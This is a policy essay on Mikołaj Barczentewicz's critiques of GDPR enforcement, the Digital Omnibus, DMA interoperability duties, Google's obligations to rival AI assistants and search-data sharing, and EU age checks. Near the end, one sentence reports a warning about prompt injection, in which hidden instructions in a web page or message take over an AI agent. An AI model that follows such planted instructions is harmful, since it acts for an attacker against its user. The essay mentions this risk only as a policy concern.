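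The Board accepted that legitimate interests can be a lawful basis for training if the developer passes the usual test. It suggested measures that might help, such as excluding certain sources, letting people opt out and filtering outputs. Meta welcomed the conclusion but told Fortune (2024) that it was frustrated by "many months of unnecessary delay".

The Board also said that the GDPR does not apply to the later use of an unlawfully trained model if the model is truly anonymous. Otherwise the earlier breach may make that use unlawful too, so a company that adopts someone else's model should check how the developer trained it. In serious cases an authority could order the developer to delete the model, which could be worse for a small company than a fine.

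### Barczentewicz's reply

In *The EDPB's AI Opinion Shows the Need for GDPR Enforcement Reform*, Barczentewicz objected that the Board had given companies a long list of things to try and no assurance that any of them would be enough. This is fair, because the Board left nearly every conclusion to the national authorities, which can disagree about the same documents. The Board could have described a few typical models and said how it would judge them, though even this would not have protected companies completely, because people can sue for compensation under the GDPR whatever a regulator has promised.

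Barczentewicz then argues that uncertainty combined with heavy fines drives investment away, and he asks why anyone with a choice would start an AI company in the EU. This is plausible, especially for a startup that a €20 million fine would bankrupt, but he gives no figures on how many companies have stayed away. A founder who moves to California would also remain subject to the GDPR unless they gave up European customers. He later conceded in *The Digital Omnibus Won’t Work Without Enforcement Reform* that many entrepreneurs are not aware of the risk at all.

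He attributes the regulators' behaviour to what he calls "privacy myopia". Nobody inside the enforcement process represents innovation or free expression. Companies can argue for those interests, but only when it suits them, and some companies welcome strict privacy rules because they keep competitors out. Ordinary people who would benefit from a new service therefore have no one to represent them.

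His best example comes from the rules on cookies. The Board's guidelines treat even ordinary web address parameters as access to a user's device, which normally requires consent. As he reads them, a website would need a would-be fraudster's consent before using tools to detect fraud. The French authority, the CNIL, fits his theory poorly because he praises its practical guidance on AI training. He replies that a moderate authority can't change practice across the EU and that the Board may overrule it. He writes that the Board made the Irish authority raise its planned fine from about €30 million to €225 million in a dispute over WhatsApp's privacy notices.

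Barczentewicz concluded that enforcement needs reform more urgently than the text of the GDPR, which he considered flexible enough to balance privacy against other interests. He cited Recital 4, under which data protection is not an absolute right, and the legitimate interests test. Florence G'sell, a law professor writing in the Network Law Review (2025), gives reasons to doubt that flexibility. She finds legitimate interests a difficult basis for AI, partly because the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that Meta could not rely on it to track and profile users for advertising. A more sympathetic regulator could not simply ignore the court's interpretation.

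Article 9 is an even clearer problem for Barczentewicz's claim, because a regulator who cares deeply about innovation still has to find an exception for the neighbour's illness. He now says so himself. In comments for ICLE in March 2026, which he quotes in his July post, he argued that without a new exception developers must either guarantee that no sensitive data gets into the training data or give up training in the EU. In 2025, he said he also wanted changes to the text because regulators and courts had by then interpreted it strictly.

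### Who should enforce the GDPR

Barczentewicz has suggested several remedies. Regulators could publish safe harbours, meaning conditions under which they promise not to act. Legislators could hand enforcement to officials who answer to elected politicians, or move the power to fine to an authority with a broader mandate, which he imagines as an "innovation and rights protection authority". They could instead let the present authorities keep investigating but require them to sue in an ordinary court.

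Any of these has to respect the guarantee of independent supervision in Article 8(3) of the EU Charter, which Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU repeats. In 2010 the Court of Justice ruled against Germany because state governments supervised the data protection authorities responsible for private companies. Germany had argued from democratic accountability, much as Barczentewicz does. His proposal for politically accountable enforcement would therefore probably require changing the Treaty and the Charter. But the Court also said that parliaments may define the authorities' powers and require them to report. It described the authorities' task as striking a fair balance between privacy and the free movement of personal data, which is closer to his view of their job than he acknowledges.

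The lawsuit option is much safer because Article 83(9) of the GDPR already lets courts impose the fines in countries whose legal systems do not allow administrative fines, such as Denmark. An authority with a broader mandate might also be lawful if it were independent, though a duty to promote growth could make its independence harder to defend.

He has since combined these ideas in a plan for an EU tribunal, first set out in *A serious target for improving EU regulation*. National authorities would investigate the most important cross-border cases and the tribunal would decide them. Economists and generalist judges would sit on it, and special advocates would argue for interests such as free expression. The tribunal would have to explain in every decision how it weighed those interests, and it would approve the EDPB's guidelines and opinions before they became final.

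Barczentewicz argues that creating the tribunal needs no Treaty change, because Article 257 allows the EU to create specialised courts. He does not deal with Article 8(3), but an independent tribunal could probably satisfy it, since the authorities would still investigate. Article 257 is a greater obstacle, because it requires members qualified for judicial office, which would exclude most economists, and it lets such courts decide actions and proceedings, not approve draft guidelines. His precedent, the Unified Patent Court, doesn't help much, because member states created it by a separate international agreement. A new tribunal would also have to follow the Court of Justice's existing case law.

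He also praises a simpler model, a British law of 2025 that requires the UK's data protection regulator to consider innovation, competition and crime prevention, and to report on its work to Parliament. The EU could impose similar duties without replacing any institution, and this fits the 2010 judgment better than his other proposals do. He cites a related suggestion by the Italian lawyers Luca Bolognini and Enrico Capparelli that an authority should have to assess how a decision would affect innovation and other rights before taking it.

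The EDPB, by contrast, presented data protection in Opinion 28/2024 as supporting innovation and other rights, not as an interest to trade against them. Its legal task is to ensure that authorities apply the GDPR consistently, and it has no mandate for economic policy. Others think enforcement is too weak. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025) argued that GDPR reform should strengthen enforcement, and the Italian case shows why someone might think so.

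### The GDPR part of the Digital Omnibus

The Commission's November 2025 proposal took up many of Barczentewicz's points about the legal text but almost none about enforcement. Under its new definition of personal data, for example, if a hospital replaced patients' names with codes and sent the records to a laboratory that had no realistic way to identify anyone, the records would remain personal data for the hospital but not for the laboratory. The Court of Justice had already moved in this direction.

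noyb fears that companies would split up their data to escape the GDPR. Barczentewicz answers that separating names from records is good for privacy. This is convincing for the laboratory but less so for advertising, where a company can follow and target someone for years under a code without ever learning the person's name.

Article 88c, the proposed clause on legitimate interests and AI, would also give people an unconditional right to object. A new exception in Article 9(2)(k) would cover sensitive data that ends up in training sets despite efforts to keep it out. If removing such data from a model took disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to stop the model from revealing it. Barczentewicz worries about how this requirement would apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once the developer has published the weights, it cannot control what people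 get out of them.

Article 41a would let the Commission specify when pseudonymised data falls outside the GDPR. In their joint opinion of February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, asked legislators to delete the article, arguing that the Board's forthcoming guidance would be a "better vehicle". Barczentewicz took this as proof that the enforcer wants to define the scope of its own powers. He also complained that the 47-page opinion contains nothing about the Board's accountability, though the Commission had not proposed reforming it.

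Barczentewicz has a point about Article 41a, since companies can challenge the Commission's implementing acts in court far more easily than the Board's guidance. Olejnik, a privacy researcher who had filed a complaint against OpenAI in Poland, called this clause the best addition in the reform. But the Commission has its own interests, and Barczentewicz criticises it for insisting that the search data it wants Google to share with rivals is no longer personal.

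Critics object to the package as a whole. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, called it "the biggest attack on European's digital rights in years", according to Linklaters. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) argues that the Commission made substantive changes without fully assessing their effects, which leaves the changes open to legal challenge. Barczentewicz has reason to take this objection seriously, because he criticises the EDPB for changing the law through guidelines without an impact assessment.

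By May 2026 the member states were moving towards the regulators' position. A compromise draft from Cyprus, which then chaired the Council, dropped the new definition and Article 88c, and moved parts of both into the recitals. It also dropped the unconditional right to object. Barczentewicz wanted to restore both sides of that bargain, the clear legal basis for developers and the stronger right to object for everyone else. The draft kept the exception for sensitive data, but only where the data's presence was "incidental and residual". It replaced Article 41a with an instruction to the EDPB to issue an opinion, and gave the Board several new tasks. He thought the reform would strengthen the Board.

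The draft failed after several governments, including Germany and Poland, reportedly objected. Ireland took over the chair in July and reopened the main questions. Around the same time, the EDPB accepted in draft guidelines on anonymisation that whether data is personal depends on who holds it. Barczentewicz now regards the fight over the definition as mostly symbolic. He thinks the guidelines are too vague to use, so companies need practical rules with legal weight. Under the Commission's version of Article 41a, following its criteria would count only as "an element" in showing that data is no longer personal. He wants following the criteria to create a strong presumption of compliance.

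Members of the European Parliament have filed some amendments that would delete Article 88c and the exception for sensitive data, and others that would broaden them. Until Parliament and the member states settle on a text, developers who train on web data in Europe have to rely on Opinion 28/2024 and on the existing exceptions in Article 9.

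## Security and privacy under the Digital Markets Act and online safety laws

Barczentewicz argues that EU lawmakers pursued competition in the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and gave privacy and security too little thought, whereas he thinks privacy regulators neglect every interest except privacy. The DMA makes gatekeepers open their devices, services and data to other companies. This access can help fraudsters and careless companies as well as honest rivals, so the risk depends largely on how far gatekeepers may vet those who seek it. Barczentewicz argues that the safeguards differ from one duty to the next, and that some are missing or too weak.

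### What could go wrong

Barczentewicz explains the risks of a broad interoperability mandate in a 2023 paper, *Interpreting the EU Digital Markets Act Consistently with the EU Charter's Rights*. His main example is Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that used data on more than 50 million Facebook users. The data came from an app with only 270,000 users, who had agreed to share information about their Facebook contacts. Facebook now blocks apps that try to extract data this way. Barczentewicz fears that under such a mandate it could no longer block them once a user had clicked "yes", which people who want to play a game tend to do without much thought.

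Impersonation is another danger if people on other networks can message Facebook users directly, because criminals could set up their own network and pose as someone's friends. Phone networks already have this problem, since callers can often fake the number that appears on the screen. Security could also suffer if a company needed outside approval before changing the interface that rivals use, because an attacker can copy millions of profiles in seconds.

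Supporters of interoperability accept much of this. Barczentewicz takes his list of risks from Cory Doctorow and Bennett Cyphers, who favour broad mandates but want new privacy laws to go with them. He answers that such laws do little against criminals in countries that will not enforce them. That is true, but Facebook chose to give the app access to its users' data without any law requiring it, so the example is also a reason not to leave security entirely to gatekeepers.

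### Different duties, different safeguards

Barczentewicz compared the safeguards in *DMA Update* (2022), shortly before the DMA became law. The main differences remain in the final text.

| Duty | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Connecting with other messaging services (Article 7) | The gatekeeper must preserve the level of security it gives its own users, including any end-to-end encryption |
| Allowing apps and app stores from elsewhere (Article 6(4)) | The gatekeeper may take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the device's integrity, and may offer further security settings, but not as defaults |
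| Opening device features to rivals (Article 6(7)) | The gatekeeper may take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect integrity |
| Letting users switch between services (Article 6(6)) | None |

Under the Digital Markets Act's messaging rule, WhatsApp need not connect with a service that would make its users less safe, and users have to opt in. Barczentewicz approved of this rule and wanted legislators to extend it to the other duties. He thought the EU should keep this standard even if it excluded so many services that the duty to connect had no practical effect for years.

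The rule on apps worries him because a gatekeeper may be fined for protecting its users if the Commission or a court decides that a milder measure would have been enough. This gives the company a reason to be lax about security. The rule on device features has the same problem and also permits fewer kinds of protection. A fraudster can trick someone into revealing a bank password while the phone works as it should, and it is doubtful whether preventing this counts as protecting the phone's "integrity".

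### The Charter and the phishing site

The 2023 paper offers a legal remedy, using Article 6(6) as its example. This article forbids gatekeepers to restrict users from switching between or subscribing to services they reach through the gatekeeper's platform. Browsers count as platforms here. Their makers keep lists of phishing sites, which imitate a bank or an email service to steal passwords, and warn users or block access. Barczentewicz argues that a literal reading of Article 6(6) would forbid the blocking, because a phishing site is also a service that people reach through the browser. Security warnings could also breach another provision, which forbids gatekeepers to present choices in a non-neutral way.

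Article 8(1) of the Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers to comply with the GDPR and with cybersecurity law when they carry out their duties. Barczentewicz doubts that this solves the problem. A browser runs on the user's own computer, and its maker might not process any personal data when someone visits a site, so the GDPR might not require the maker to block anything.

If the literal reading of Article 6(6) is right, the DMA obliges companies to weaken their users' protection and so limits the rights in Articles 7 and 8 of the EU Charter. Article 52(1) of the Charter allows such limits only if they are necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Barczentewicz accepts that free choice is a legitimate aim and that Article 6(6) might promote it. But he argues that Article 6(6), read literally, is not necessary, because legislators could at least have added the safeguards they wrote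 into Article 6(4). He also thinks that, on this reading, it lacks the "clear and precise rules" that the Court of Justice required in *Digital Rights Ireland*, the 2014 judgment that struck down the EU's Data Retention Directive.

The Court would not have to strike down Article 6(6) as well, because it prefers to interpret EU laws in a way that keeps them valid. In 2022 it upheld a directive on airline passenger data by reading into it limits that the text did not contain. Barczentewicz would likewise read Article 6(6) as never requiring a gatekeeper to restrict users' privacy or data protection. He rejects the more modest solution of letting gatekeepers take "strictly necessary" precautions. He argues that the rights belong to the users, and that permitting precautions does not help them if the gatekeeper chooses not to take any.

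The phishing example is not very convincing. Someone who lands on a fake bank page is not trying to switch banks, so a court could protect phishing filters without relying on the Charter. The argument is more useful for Article 6(7), where "integrity" has more than one possible meaning and the Charter could support the broader one. His solution is also very broad, because almost any sharing of data restricts someone's privacy a little, and he concedes that some will see it as significantly limiting the DMA's effectiveness. The solution is also hard to reconcile with his complaint that regulators treat privacy as if it outweighed everything else, unless he is only describing how the courts now rank these rights.

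He applied a similar analysis to messaging in a July 2023 article for Lawfare. The messaging duty has a good safeguard, so his concern is that officials might weaken that safeguard to let more services connect.

### Since the duties took effect

The first gatekeepers had to comply with the DMA from 7 March 2024, and the Commission held public workshops with them soon afterwards. Barczentewicz discusses these workshops in *Does the DMA Let Gatekeepers Protect Data Privacy and Security?* (2024). Around the same time, Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, told the European Parliament that it was "complete nonsense" to blame the DMA for unsafe devices, because companies could decide how to make their products both safe and compliant. Barczentewicz concluded that, if so, regulators must leave companies enough room to make those decisions.

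The companies' first measures gave Barczentewicz some hope. WhatsApp based its connection to other services on the encryption protocol it already used, and wanted users to be able to tell outside chats from its own. But it could not control the other services' apps, so it could no longer guarantee that only the sender and recipient could read messages exchanged with them. Apple introduced "notarization", in which software and human reviewers check apps from outside its store for known malware and serious fraud.

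Barczentewicz feared that officials would treat the GDPR as sufficient protection, or dismiss security measures as self-serving. He admitted that gatekeepers profit from keeping data to themselves, but pointed out that their users may benefit too. Critics of the gatekeepers also worry about this overlap between security and self-interest. The competition lawyer Damien Geradin, whom he quotes in the 2023 paper, warned that Apple and Google might protect their app store monopolies "in the guise of user security".

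In 2025, after a second round of workshops, Barczentewicz accused the Commission of systematically dismissing privacy and security. His evidence in *EU DMA workshops* comes mostly from the gatekeepers, and he has consulted for companies with an interest in the DMA. Google said users were 50 times more likely to encounter malware outside its app store. Amazon reported that more than 75% of the companies applying for access to its customers' data operated from outside the EU, and that many seemed to be data aggregators with opaque privacy policies. Apple said some companies had asked to read every message and email on a user's device.

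None of this shows that a DMA duty has caused a breach. Android allowed apps from outside Google Play long before the DMA, so the risk in Google's figure predates the law. Amazon learned about the applicants by vetting them, which suggests that vetting works when the law allows it. Apple described requests, and a request for someone's messages does no harm if Apple can refuse it.

Compliance costs may be high. The Commission had expected all gatekeepers together to spend about €10 million a year, but Amazon said its own costs were "multiple orders of magnitude" higher. Taken literally, that means at least €1 billion, though Amazon gave no exact figure. There is little evidence of benefits, at least for search data, which hardly any company had taken up by 2026.

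### AI assistants on Android

In January 2026 the Commission began to specify what Google must do for rival AI assistants under Article 6(7). The features under consideration included detecting a spoken "wake word", reading the screen and monitoring sound from the speakers. In ICLE's *Opening Pandora's Interface*, Barczentewicz asks how much security risk is acceptable for the sake of interoperability. An assistant that can read the screen could see a bank balance or a private message without breaking into either app.

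Barczentewicz was concerned about a precedent from March 2025, when the Commission ordered Apple to open features such as Bluetooth pairing to other companies' devices. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), the Commission reasoned that legislators had deliberately accepted only integrity as a justification for restrictions, and had rejected cybersecurity and data protection. It also said gatekeepers could not refuse a company access merely because they did not trust it. Barczentewicz pointed out that, under this approach, an assistant with access to the screen and speaker audio could face weaker safeguards than an ordinary downloaded app. He wanted the Commission to explain how Article 6(7) leaves room for security controls.

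Rivals without access to these features have a lot to lose. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2026) considers the Commission's move significant because AI assistants are becoming the main way people reach digital services on their phones. OSnews quotes Timothy Nibeaudeau of Home Assistant, a smart-home project that wanted to use the wake-word feature. He thought Google's only reason for the limits was "to give itself the upper hand".

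The European Commission adopted its decision on 16 July 2026. According to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on AI services, Google must open eleven Android features by August 2027, but one part of the wake-word duty applies a year later. Users must consent to the access. For five sensitive features, including controlling other apps and reading data stored on the device, Google may require assistants to meet privacy and security standards. Both Google and independent bodies will be able to certify the assistants.

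This gives Barczentewicz much of what he wanted. According to Wolters Kluwer's analysis, the certification scheme clearly departs from the Apple decision, and the Commission probably considers AI agents riskier than connected devices. The analysis also criticises the scheme for letting Google help decide which of its competitors qualify, under conditions as vague as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". A broader security exception therefore makes the pretext problem worse unless outsiders can check how Google uses it.

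The five features leave a large gap because they do not include "ambient data", the live stream from a phone's microphone, camera, screen and speakers. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (2026), the Google security executives Dave Kleidermacher and Eugene Liderman object that any unvetted app could watch and listen in the background. They also complain that users will be able to bypass certification for the other features. The Commission answers that rival assistants must meet the same conditions on consent and awareness as Google's own. Equal conditions are fair to rivals, but they do not protect a user whom a scammer has persuaded to click "allow".

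Kleidermacher and Liderman also warn of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or message take over an AI agent. Google's Gemini faces the same risk, so prompt injection is a better reason to test every assistant than to keep rival assistants out.

### Search data

Article 6(11) requires Google to share data about searches with other search engines after anonymising its users' personal data. Search engines learn from what people type and which results they click, and Google has far more of this information than anyone else. But searches can be revealing, such as when a person types their own name or combines a rare illness with the name of a small village.

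Google first responded by sharing only queries that at least 30 signed-in users had entered worldwide over 13 months. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on search data, this method removed 90 to 100% of unique queries. Google also excluded AI chatbots with search functions from receiving the data. Privacy might explain the missing queries, but it is a less obvious reason to exclude these competitors.

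According to slides from the Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026), a better method could keep far more of the data. In a test on English searches from DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, it excluded 7.25% of searches, and the estimate for Google's scale is about 2%. These figures count all searches, including popular ones, so they are not directly comparable with the Commission's figure for unique queries, but they suggest that Google may have removed much more than privacy required.

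The Commission published its own draft in April 2026. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable*, the draft would let a name or other term stay in the data if more than 50 signed-in users had searched for it in 13 months. Google would also remove unusually long queries and make details such as location less precise. The article argues that a query can be unique without identifying anyone, which is surely right for an odd combination of ordinary words.

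In ICLE's *The European Commission's Search-Data Trust Fall*, Barczentewicz argues that the Commission's draft would not make search data anonymous. Under the Court of Justice's test, the risk of re-identification must be insignificant in reality. He thinks the technical steps do not achieve this, and that the Commission relies on contracts and audits to cover the remaining risk. But a skilled company might break its contract, and an auditor may find out only after the data has leaked. The privacy researcher Olejnik found that an attacker could search for a person's name from 50 Google accounts, and the name would then stay on the list of permitted terms for five years.

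The final decision, also of 16 July, is stricter than the draft in at least one respect, because each user must be in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language, up from 50. Google must remove rare terms such as full names and street addresses, but the Commission does not say in its summary how rare a term must be, so it is unclear whether Olejnik's attack would still work. Companies must pass an independent audit before they receive any data, and they may not use it to train general-purpose AI models.

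Even so, the European Commission says that the contracts "bring the residual risk of re-identification down to an insignificant level". This implies that the technical steps alone do not, which is Barczentewicz's main point. *Anonymisation, Two Ways* describes a similar disagreement within the EU's institutions. The EDPB accepts that controls on the recipient matter, but it does not accept that a promise of good behaviour can make data anonymous while realistic ways of identifying people remain.

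According to the Commission, shared searches can still be personal data about the people they mention. If someone searches for the footballer Kylian Mbappé, Google must anonymise the person who searched, but the query is still personal data about Mbappé. The GDPR therefore applies to the companies that receive it, and they need a lawful basis to use it. The Commission's position is narrower than the one Barczentewicz attributes to it, but it still depends on nobody being able to identify the searcher.

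Google must start sharing the data in January 2027. On 29 September it challenged both decisions at the EU's General Court, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. It also asked the court to suspend the search-data order, as The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports. The cases could show how much weight the court gives privacy and security when interpreting the DMA.

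### Age checks

Barczentewicz has recently raised similar concerns about online safety law. The proposed EU KIDS Act would bar children under 15 from having accounts on certain social networks and video-sharing services, although 13- and 14-year-olds could have accounts controlled by a guardian. It would also require services to build in broader protections for children. In "Proof of Age, Leap of Faith", a post listed in *The Archives*, he explains that both measures depend on age assurance, meaning methods of checking a user's age, and calls this a "security gamble".

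A service cannot identify the 14-year-olds without also checking many adults. If it collects identity documents, they become a target for thieves. A better system would confirm that someone is old enough without revealing who they are, but its software would also have to be secure. Hackers quickly broke into the EU's own age-verification app, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *When regulators build the age verification app*. The app is meant to help platforms protect minors until the EU's digital identity wallet replaces it. Platforms already have this duty under Article 28 of the Digital Services Act, so the security of age checks matters whether or not the KIDS Act passes.
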